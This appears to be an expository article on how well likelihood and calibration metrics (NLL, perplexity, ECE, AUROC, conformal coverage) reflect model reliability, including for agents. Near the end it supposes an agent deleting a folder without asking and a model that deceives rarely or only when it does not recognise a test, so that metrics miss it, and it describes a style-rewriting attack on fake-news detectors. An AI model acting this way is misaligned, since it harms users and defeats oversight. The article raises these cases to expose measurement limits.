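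The 39% somewhat understates the value of a low loss. Where accuracy jumps suddenly, it is hard to forecast, but models with lower loss still do better. Some trends were also missed because the models compared had too narrow a range of losses, as Lourie and colleagues found for one reading-comprehension task. Averaging accuracy over several benchmarks also makes the trend clearer. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, the mean accuracy on five benchmarks followed a single curve against bits per byte of held-out text, whatever the model's size and training strategy.

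The two findings are compatible because they concern different predictions. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) write in *Small-Scale Experiments* that models pretrained on the same data have equal capabilities if they have equal perplexity, even when no one could have predicted those capabilities. They assume this correspondence in their experiments on models with 4 to 268 million parameters, so their results aren't further evidence for it. The correspondence also may not hold for other kinds of data. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026), pretraining loss fell steadily with more data, computation or parameters, but results on chemical prediction tasks varied widely.

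### One listed answer, many wordings

In the bath example, the model's most probable reply is sensible, but the evaluator would mark the model wrong because "puddle" has the highest probability among the listed options. Holtzman and colleagues call this splitting of probability among paraphrases "surface form competition". It lowers the probability of rare or oddly specific wordings the most. When they asked GPT-3 why a bar closed, the log-probability was about −16 for "it was 3 AM" and −20 for "it was 3:30AM", so the first answer was about 55 times as likely as the second, though both are good.

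Their remedy divides the probability of an answer $y$ after the question $x$ by its probability after a short neutral phrase, such as "the answer is:",

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid \text{neutral phrase})}.$$

If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.00001 after the neutral phrase and "puddle" has 0.0001, the scores are 400 and 60, so the correct option scores higher. For the largest GPT-3 model, this scoring method raised zero-shot accuracy on OpenBookQA from 33.2% to 58.0%. On HellaSwag, though, it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%, while dividing the log-probability by length instead raised accuracy to 77.2%. Because the scores are ratios rather than probabilities, the evaluator must convert them into a distribution before computing NLL.

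The ratio seems to do more than remove competition between wordings, so its gains don't prove that competition was the problem. Holtzman and colleagues tested the effect of competition by reversing questions. They scored the same string, "the bar closed", after each candidate reason, which leaves no alternative wordings to compete. They conclude that competition was the main cause of the low scores. But across their eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, reversing the questions raised the accuracy of plain string scoring by only 0.7 points on average, while the ratio raised it by 2.9 points on the original questions. The reversed questions may read less naturally, which would hide some of the benefit of removing competition.

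Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found a way to tell when competition could change a prediction. The probability left over after summing the listed options is the most that unlisted wordings can hold. If this remainder is smaller than the gap between the top two options, even giving all of it to the runner-up wouldn't change the prediction. With 0.55 on "whirlpool bath" and 0.35 on "puddle", the remainder is 0.10 and the gap is 0.20, so the prediction would stay the same. In the earlier table, the remainder is 0.988 and the gap is 0.002, so competition could change the prediction.

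With instruction-tuned models, listing the options in the prompt and adding two worked examples made the prediction safe for at least 95% of questions. But raising the total probability of the options didn't reliably improve accuracy. For some base models, including OPT 30B, listing the options raised that probability but lowered accuracy substantially. If answer-string NLL falls after the prompt is changed, the model may therefore have learned only which strings are allowed.

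### The loss on the right answer omits the wrong ones

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to the correct option of a four-option question. If each wrong option gets 0.2, the model answers correctly. If one wrong option gets the remaining 0.6, it answers incorrectly. The answer-string NLL is 0.92 nats in both cases. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, use this example to explain why accuracy is hard to forecast.

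One study measured how strongly the score on each question correlated with training compute, across five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. Rescaling that probability over the listed options cut the share to about 40%. Switching to the Brier score made little difference, and switching to accuracy weakened the correlations further.

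As models improve, the probabilities they assign to right and wrong options tend to rise together, presumably because the models learn what kind of answer fits the question. But for any given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. These variations don't average out over many questions, because shifting probability from one wrong option to another can change the model's answer to one question but not to another.

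Answer-string NLL follows computation closely because it leaves out the wrong options, but whether the model picks the right answer depends on those options. Closed-list NLL includes them, which makes it better for judging a finished model, but it is harder to forecast, so answer-string NLL is better for planning the next one.

### Test text in the training data

A held-out score is valid only if the test text was not in the training data. Suppose a model's loss is 2.4 nats per token on new text and it has memorised 2% of the test set, where its loss is close to zero. The average loss falls to 2.35, and perplexity falls from 11.0 to 10.5. Because likelihood is so sensitive to small changes, even a small leak like this can look like a modest but genuine improvement.

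The GPT-2 team checked for overlap between the training data and the test sets by looking for eight-token sequences that appeared in both. On average, 3.2% of the sequences in common test sets also appeared in GPT-2's training data, compared with 5.9% that appeared in those test sets' own training data. On LAMBADA, removing every passage with any overlap changed perplexity from 8.6 to 8.7 and accuracy from 63.2% to 62.9%.

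Radford and colleagues concluded that overlap between training and test text gave a small but consistent benefit. This is reassuring about GPT-2, because the team had deliberately removed Wikipedia from its training text and could search all 40 gigabytes that remained. The reassurance doesn't extend to later models, which learned from far larger collections that outsiders can rarely inspect. Searching for exact sequences also misses paraphrases and translations. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that one of their five model families had trained on benchmark questions, because it behaved slightly differently from the rest, but they didn't test this. Text written after a model's training data was collected is a safer test, just as newer photographs are for image models.

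### One wrong token in a long text

Averaging over many tokens can hide an error on the only token that matters. Suppose a model has to copy a string of 999 zeros followed by a one. It gives "0" a probability of 0.9999 at every position, so it copies the last digit wrongly. The loss on that digit is 9.2 nats, but the average over all 1,000 digits is only 0.009 nats, a perplexity of 1.009.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove that such failures are unavoidable for a broad class of transformers. If a model that always picks its most likely token can copy some infinitely long string with near-certainty, then for every sufficiently large length there is another string that it copies wrongly with a perplexity close to 1. They saw the predicted pattern in a small transformer trained to copy and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma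 3 4B. The theorem covers an artificial task, but long documents pose the same difficulty when a question depends on one name or figure. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) notes that other researchers have questioned perplexity as a predictor for long-context generation.

### Low loss on human text, drift in generated text

Text NLL scores each token after a passage that a person wrote. When a model generates text, each token follows the model's own earlier output, mistakes included. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured what this difference does. For a model $\hat{p}$ and human text from a distribution $p^*$, they compare

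$$H = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim \hat{p}}\left[-\ln \hat{p}(Y)\right] \quad \text{and} \quad L = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim p^*}\left[-\ln \hat{p}(Y)\right].$$

$H$ is the entropy of the model's own output, and $L$ is its loss on human text. A model is entropy calibrated when $H = L$. Suppose a model chooses between two words with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 0.50 nats. If people also use the first word 80% of the time, the loss is also 0.50. If people use it only 60% of the time, the loss is 0.78, and the model is overconfident. Overconfident models tend to produce repetitive text, and underconfident models tend to produce incoherent text.

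A model whose entropy equals its loss isn't necessarily good, and neither is one with an ECE of zero. A model that assigns the same probability to every token in its vocabulary is perfectly entropy calibrated but generates gibberish. Comparing entropy with loss is informative only for models that already have a low loss.

Cao and colleagues tested base models from four families: Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion), Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion) and Pythia (410 million to 12 billion). Each model continued Wikipedia articles from WikiText-103, stories from WritingPrompts, and solutions to programming problems from CodeContests. For each of 5,000 examples per dataset, the model received 128 tokens of the human version and generated up to 1,024 more.

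The models' loss per token on human text stayed flat or fell slightly as the text went on. In their own output, the entropy per token rose, and the gap between the two widened with length. The loss on human text alone does not reveal this drift.

For Wikipedia and stories, larger models drifted almost as much as smaller ones. Cao and colleagues fitted a power law in which the gap between entropy and loss is proportional to model size raised to an exponent, where an exponent of zero means that the gap doesn't shrink as models grow.

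| Dataset | Exponent predicted by theory | Older families (Llama 2, Pythia) | Newer families (Llama 3, Qwen2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| WritingPrompts | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| CodeContests | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

With an exponent of −0.13, a model ten times as large has a gap only 26% smaller. With −0.35, the gap is 55% smaller.

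The predictions come from a deliberately simple theory. It assumes that a model learns from $m$ tokens, in which the $i$-th most common token has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, and that the model's output derails if it generates a token it saw only once in training. The chance of this at each step is proportional to $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$. For the two collections of prose, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data barely helps, because there are always new rare words. For code, $\alpha$ is about 1.5, so the exponent is about $-1/3$ and more data helps more. The match with the measured exponents is encouraging, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three datasets are too few to confirm the explanation.

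In practice, people do get long, coherent answers from language models. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning and sampling at a temperature below 1 lower the entropy of the output. Both also raise the loss on human text, because they take probability away from less common phrasings that people use. In the largest instruction-tuned models, entropy was too low rather than too high.

Comparing a base model with a chat model by perplexity mostly shows which one produces text more like web text. Text NLL can therefore rank a base model above its post-trained version even when the post-trained version gives better answers. In the comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, for example, post-training raised accuracy on exam questions in all six pairs of models.

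The trade-off may be avoidable. Cao and colleagues prove that a model could lower its entropy without raising its loss if it adjusted each candidate token's probability according to how uncertain the rest of the text would be after that token. The procedure would need a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary, so nobody can use it on a real model yet.

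## Does a good score justify trust?

A low ECE or NLL describes one model on one set of questions. People who cite it usually want a broader conclusion, that users can trust the model. That conclusion follows only with several further assumptions, which papers seldom spell out:

1. The model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.
2. Choosing the model with the better score leads to cheaper decisions.
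3. What holds on average also holds for the user's own group of inputs.
4. The test resembles the way people will use the model.
5. The failures that matter would show up in the probabilities of answers.

### Confidence has to separate right answers from wrong ones

Selective prediction, in which a model defers its least confident answers, helps only if those answers are wrong more often than the rest. Two numbers describe the result at a given confidence threshold: the share of questions the model answers and the error rate among those answers. AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

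In the first section's comparison, Model B gave 500 answers with a confidence of 0.98, of which 490 were right, and 500 with a confidence of 0.62, of which 310 were right. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 800 × 200 = 160,000 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 93,100 pairs and the same confidence in 63,800. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (93,100 + 31,900)/160,000, or about 0.78. Model A's AUROC is only 0.5, although both models have an ECE of zero.

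ECE and NLL can favour the model that is worse at flagging its errors. *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) describes two classifiers that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay level. One is right 95% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.95. The other is right 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong.

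| Measure | Always 0.95 | 0.6 when right, 0.4 when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 40% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.40 |
| NLL | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| Brier score | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An investor who is free to skip trades should prefer the less accurate classifier. By acting only on its 0.6 predictions, the investor would skip 60% of the trades but never be wrong, while every trade based on the other classifier has a 5% chance of being wrong. Someone with labelled examples could also bring the less accurate classifier's ECE down to zero by replacing its confidences of 0.6 with 1 and 0.4 with 0. AUROC isn't always the right measure either. Galil and colleagues point out that a weather forecaster who has to publish a probability every day can't abstain, so calibration matters more for that job.

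They then measured AUROC and ECE for 523 image classifiers on ImageNet. A better AUROC tended to go with a better ECE, but only loosely, with a rank correlation of −0.44. The correlation was −0.74 among 33 ResNets but +0.76 among 28 XCiT transformers, where the models that were best at ranking their errors tended to have the worst ECEs.

Galil and colleagues also describe zero-shot CLIP models as well calibrated for their size. Their best CLIP result, an ECE of 1.3%, beat 96% of the other models, but it isn't zero-shot because the model used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled images and placed on top of CLIP's image encoder. Cook and Song's comparison is more direct evidence for zero-shot language models, since the verbal confidence scale had the best ECE and the worst AUROC.

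Temperature scaling can change the AUROC too. It never changes an image's predicted class, but it can change which of two images has the higher confidence. Suppose one image's top class leads a single close rival by 1 logit, and another's leads ten rivals by 3.2 logits each. The confidences are 0.73 and 0.71. At a temperature of 0.5 they become 0.88 and 0.98, so the order reverses. In the study of 523 classifiers, temperature scaling usually improved AUROC, but it tended to lower AUROC for models that needed a temperature above 1. Levine and colleagues found that CLIP's best temperatures were above 1. If zero-shot CLIP behaves like these classifiers, correcting its ECE could make its confidence slightly less useful for detecting errors, so AUROC is worth measuring before and after.

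NLL does reward this kind of separation, because information that a model fails to use adds to its NLL. But higher accuracy also lowers NLL, so a user can't tell from a good value how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC, by contrast, could rise even as accuracy fell, if a model's least confident right answers became wrong and its confidences stayed the same. Galil and colleagues think this is only likely in artificial models, and in any case anyone who reads AUROC together with accuracy would notice.

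### The score has to track the cost of decisions

Minderer and colleagues' comparison favored the vision transformer despite its worse ECE, and it also favored the larger of two BiT classifiers, which had an error rate 0.08 lower and an ECE 0.009 higher than the smaller one. The larger model had a lower total penalty for errors and declined images as long as it declined to classify no more than 70% of images, however heavily errors were weighted. A model that declines more than 70% of images is of little practical use, so the more accurate model was the better choice for this pair.

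However, calibration could not affect the result of this test. The test fixes the share of images that the model declines, and the model declines those with the lowest confidence, so only the order of the confidences matters. Halving every confidence would make the ECE much worse but leave the result unchanged.

Calibration does matter to a user who sets a confidence threshold from the costs of errors and checks. Suppose a wrong answer costs 10 and a check by a person costs 1, so checking is worthwhile when an answer has less than a 90% chance of being right. With Model B's confidences of 0.98 and 0.62, the user accepts half the answers and checks the other half, at an average cost of 0.5 × 0.02 × 10 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.60 per question. Now suppose the model gives the same answers with confidences of 0.99 and 0.92. All of them pass the threshold, so the user checks nothing and the cost rises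 to 0.20 × 10 = 2.00 per question, twice the cost of checking everything. A user who always checked the least confident half would pay 0.60 per question in both cases.

If a clinic's staff have time to check 30% of its images, the model's confidences need to rank the images well but can be poorly calibrated. A clinic that has promised an error rate below 2% needs either accurate confidences or labelled images for setting the confidence threshold. Zero-shot users often have no labels, so keeping a promise like this depends much more on the model's calibration.

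The more accurate model isn't always the better choice when models can decline to answer. Galil and colleagues compared EfficientNet-V2-XL with a less accurate vision transformer, ViT-B/32-SAM. No confidence threshold raised EfficientNet's accuracy above 95% on the images it answered, while the transformer exceeded 95% whenever it answered fewer than half. This doesn't conflict with the results of Minderer and colleagues, who compared models of the same family, whereas these two have different designs. Minderer and colleagues also warn that the penalties for errors and abstentions are complex in real applications and may give different results.

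### The average has to hold for the group at hand

Conformal prediction gives each image a set of plausible classes, and uses labelled calibration images to make the sets just large enough to contain the correct class for a chosen share of images, such as 90%. If new images come from the same source as the calibration images, the sets will meet that target on average, however good or bad the model is. The share of sets that contain the correct class is the coverage. (Papers on selective prediction use the same word for the share of questions that a model answers.)

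*Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, an August 2026 audit, tested how far individual classes can fall below this average. It calibrated the sets for CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP on ordinary ImageNet images, with a target of 0.90, and tested them on sketches from ImageNet-Sketch. Overall coverage was about 0.86 for all three models, but it was zero for the worst class and below 0.70 for between 10% and 12% of classes. If every class had a true coverage of 0.90, chance alone would put almost none of them below 0.70 with 50 sketches per class.

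Testing only on ordinary images would not have shown a user which classes would have low coverage on sketches. Across classes, coverage on sketches had a correlation of about 0.7 with accuracy on sketches, but only 0.06 to 0.19 with the models' coverage, accuracy and confidence on ordinary images. Larger models didn't solve the problem. The largest SigLIP model recognised 73% of the sketches, but its coverage was still below 0.70 for 11% of classes.

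Adjusting the scores with unlabelled sketches brought overall coverage back to about 0.90, but coverage for the worst class stayed at zero. Only thresholds fitted for each class on labelled sketches helped much, raising the worst class to 0.75. With 15 labels per class, or 15,000 in total, it reached only about 0.53.

Coverage also differs between classes without any shift. *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) reports an overall coverage of 0.901 on ten classes of satellite images, but individual classes missed the 0.90 target by about 7 percentage points on average. When the classes were aircraft models, the average miss was about 14 points.

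The audit didn't measure ECE, but ECE can hide weak classes too. Errors in different groups can cancel, as in the earlier example of photographs and drawings, and even when they don't, a few bad classes have little effect on the average. Suppose a task has 1,000 equally common classes, and on 50 of them a model has a confidence of 0.80 but is right only 30% of the time. If it is perfectly calibrated on the other 950, its ECE is at most 0.025.

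Computing the score separately for each group works for groups that a user can recognise in advance, such as images from one hospital or questions in one language. It helps less with classes, because users see only the class that the model predicts, and an image from a badly recognised class usually gets some other label. Small groups also need a simpler measure than ECE, such as the difference between average confidence and accuracy. With 50 images, 15 bins and confidences near 0.7, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.20 by chance, while the standard error of this difference would be only about 0.065.

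### The test has to resemble use

Calibration can disappear when the inputs change. Temperature scaling, for example, made the image classifiers' confidences worse on corrupted images. Language models have a similar weakness, which people can exploit. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, gave news articles to three post-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and asked them, zero-shot, whether each article was real or fake. They then repeated the test after GPT-3.5 had rewritten the fake articles in the style of CNN or *The New York Times* and the real ones in the style of the tabloids *National Enquirer* or *The Sun*.

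On the original articles in the LUN dataset, LLaMA-3-8B was right 87% of the time and had an ECE of 0.016, about what a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance. On the rewritten articles, its accuracy averaged 49% and its ECE rose to 0.335. ECE rose by 0.23 to 0.35 across all nine combinations of model and dataset. The most damaging of the four versions of the attack always pushed accuracy below 50%, which is worse than random guessing.

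Singh and colleagues write that the models remained just as confident, which is slightly too strong for LLaMA on LUN. Its average confidence was at least 85% on the original articles and at most 82% on the rewritten ones, by the calculation used earlier for MedCLIP, which combines accuracy and ECE. Still, the drop in confidence was small and a poor warning of the 38-point drop in accuracy.

Sensational and emotional rewrites raised ECE by between 0.22 and 0.40. Neutral and objective rewrites changed it by between −0.03 and +0.10, so rewriting alone did much less damage. But all the rewrites came from GPT-3.5, whose sensational articles may be unusually alike. Singh and colleagues also had no control task, such as identifying an article's topic, so they can't tell whether the rewrites specifically disrupt judgments of truth or make any question harder. And rewriting a true article for a tabloid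 may add exaggerations, which would make some of the "real" labels doubtful.

Arguably, no benchmark score is reliable when an opponent chooses the inputs. Most users may have no such opponent, as when someone sorts holiday photographs, but people who publish fake news have good reason to disguise it. Ordinary changes, such as a new camera or a new topic, are usually milder, and users can check for them. With 100 recently labelled articles, a user could estimate accuracy with a standard error of about five percentage points, which is enough to notice a failure as large as LLaMA's.

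### The failures that matter have to show up in answer probabilities

ECE and NLL evaluate the probabilities of answers. An agent, which is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, must also decide whether to act, look something up, check its work or ask a person. In November 2026, Hu and colleagues argued that calibration should cover these decisions as well. They divide miscalibration into four kinds:

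- Probabilistic miscalibration is a failure to follow a requested distribution, as when a model asked for a random number from 1 to 10 usually picks 7.
- Semantic miscalibration is a mismatch between confidence and correctness, which is what ECE measures.
- Distributional miscalibration means that a model's outputs cover too few of the valid responses, as when its stories all use the same clichés.
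- Metacognitive miscalibration is a misjudgment of the model's own competence. An agent may guess when it should search, or spend nearly 1,000 tokens working out 2 + 3.

An agent whose confidence is perfectly calibrated, and whose ECE is therefore zero, can still make bad decisions. Suppose it is 90% sure that a folder contains nothing important, and such judgments are right 90% of the time. If deleting an important folder is a loss of 50, deleting without asking has an expected loss of 5. Asking the owner is a loss of only 1, so deleting the folder without asking is a bad decision.

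Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, reports that models' decisions can change a lot while their stated probabilities hardly change. The study gave 12 leading models questions that nobody can answer in advance, such as whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days. A model could give a probability, search the web or decline, and Aggarwal treats declining as correct. Models gave a forecast 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, and 54.0% of the time when the prompt also contained a full panel of market indicators. Between these two conditions, the average distance of their probabilities from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points. ECE for the forecasts made with the full panel was unstable, at 0.079 with five bins and 0.211 with ten.

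The rise to 54.0% makes the effect look larger than it was. If we count only forecasts at least 15 points away from 50%, the rate with the full panel is 7.5%. Most of the forecasts were therefore close to 50%, and telling a client "52%" is arguably honest. The effect also varied greatly between models. In a related experiment with market panels, three Anthropic models accounted for most of the change, while four models never gave a forecast and three nearly always did. Still, the study shows that a model's decision to answer and the probability it gives can change separately, so testing one doesn't replace testing the other.

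A low ECE on individual steps also doesn't establish how often an agent will complete a long task without error. If an agent takes ten steps with a confidence of 0.9 in each, and each step is right in 90% of runs, the ECE of the steps is zero. The share of runs without an error is 35% if the errors are independent, 90% if they all fall in the same runs, and zero if every run contains exactly one.

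Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, make the same point formally and propose measuring calibration at several checkpoints during a run. In their tests of four models, with runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all checkpoints also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs.

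Hu and colleagues respond to three objections to their broader use of "calibration". One is that the four kinds of problem it covers are separate and have separate remedies, such as web search for factual errors and better filters for needless refusals. They reply that a filter also has to estimate how likely it is to be wrong, so the same problem arises there. That is true, but it doesn't show that the four kinds have a common cause. Hu and colleagues call their scheme diagnostic rather than causal, though they also write about a shared root that developers should address.

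Another objection is that calibration will improve as models do. The reply is that Cao and colleagues found that larger models drift almost as much as smaller ones when they write long texts. But the same study found more improvement with size for code, and Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Whether calibration improves with size probably depends on the kind of calibration. The third objection is that users often want one confident answer. The reply to this is convincing, because a system can hide its uncertainty from the user and still use it to decide when to call a person.

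Scoring an agent's decisions is a more serious difficulty. An evaluator can compare a stated confidence with whether the answer was right, but whether an agent should have asked the user before acting depends on the downsides of asking, acting and failing, which differ between users. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to define calibration over a series of decisions.

Neither ECE nor NLL is evidence about harmful intent or deception. Hu and colleagues distinguish calibration from alignment, which is whether a model behaves as people want. A model can accurately predict the consequences of an action and still take one that people would object to. Tran and colleagues define reliability broadly, with ten types of task, but none of them tests alignment.

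Deception can also be too rare to noticeably affect an average. Suppose a model gives a deliberately false answer to one question in 1,000, assigning probability 0.99 to the false answer and 0.01 to the true one. This adds at most about 0.001 to its ECE and 0.005 nats to its NLL, far less than the sampling noise on most benchmarks. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense raise a similar concern about agents, which can take some actions with such low probability that standard calibration metrics don't detect them. A model that recognised the benchmark as a test could also answer honestly there and deceive people elsewhere.

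### What a careful report should state

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark result to include a calibration score, and want reviewers to treat a missing one as a flaw in the method. Developers are far from doing this: Hu and colleagues' survey of more than 20 model releases since GPT-4 also found no calibration metrics. But a bare ECE would be easy to misread, so a useful report should also give:

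- the prompt, the list of options, the source of the probabilities and any normalisation;
- any temperature or other correction, the data used to fit it, and the scores with and without it;
- the accuracy and the average confidence, which together show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident overall;
- the ECE formula, the type and number of bins, the number of test items, a confidence interval, and the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance;
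- the NLL, the NLL of a uniform guess, and the treatment of zero probabilities;
- the AUROC, and the accuracy that remains after the model defers a given share of questions;
- the accuracy and average confidence for each group that matters to users, with the number of items in each;
- known differences between the test and the intended use, including any chance that the model saw the test during training;
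- for agents, the definition of success, and whether a confidence refers to one step or to the whole run.

A short reliability report on an invented model might read: "The model answered 1,000 four-option questions zero-shot, with letter probabilities rescaled to sum to 1 and no temperature fitted. Accuracy was 72% and average confidence 81%. ECE was 0.09 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.12) with 15 equal-mass bins; a calibrated model would score about 0.03 by chance. NLL was 0.85 nats; a uniform guess would score 1.39. The model gave no option zero probability. AUROC was 0.74, and deferring the least confident 30% of answers raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. On the 100 law questions, accuracy was 51% and average confidence 78%. The questions have been public since 2021, so the model may have seen them in training, and nobody has tested it on questions from real users."
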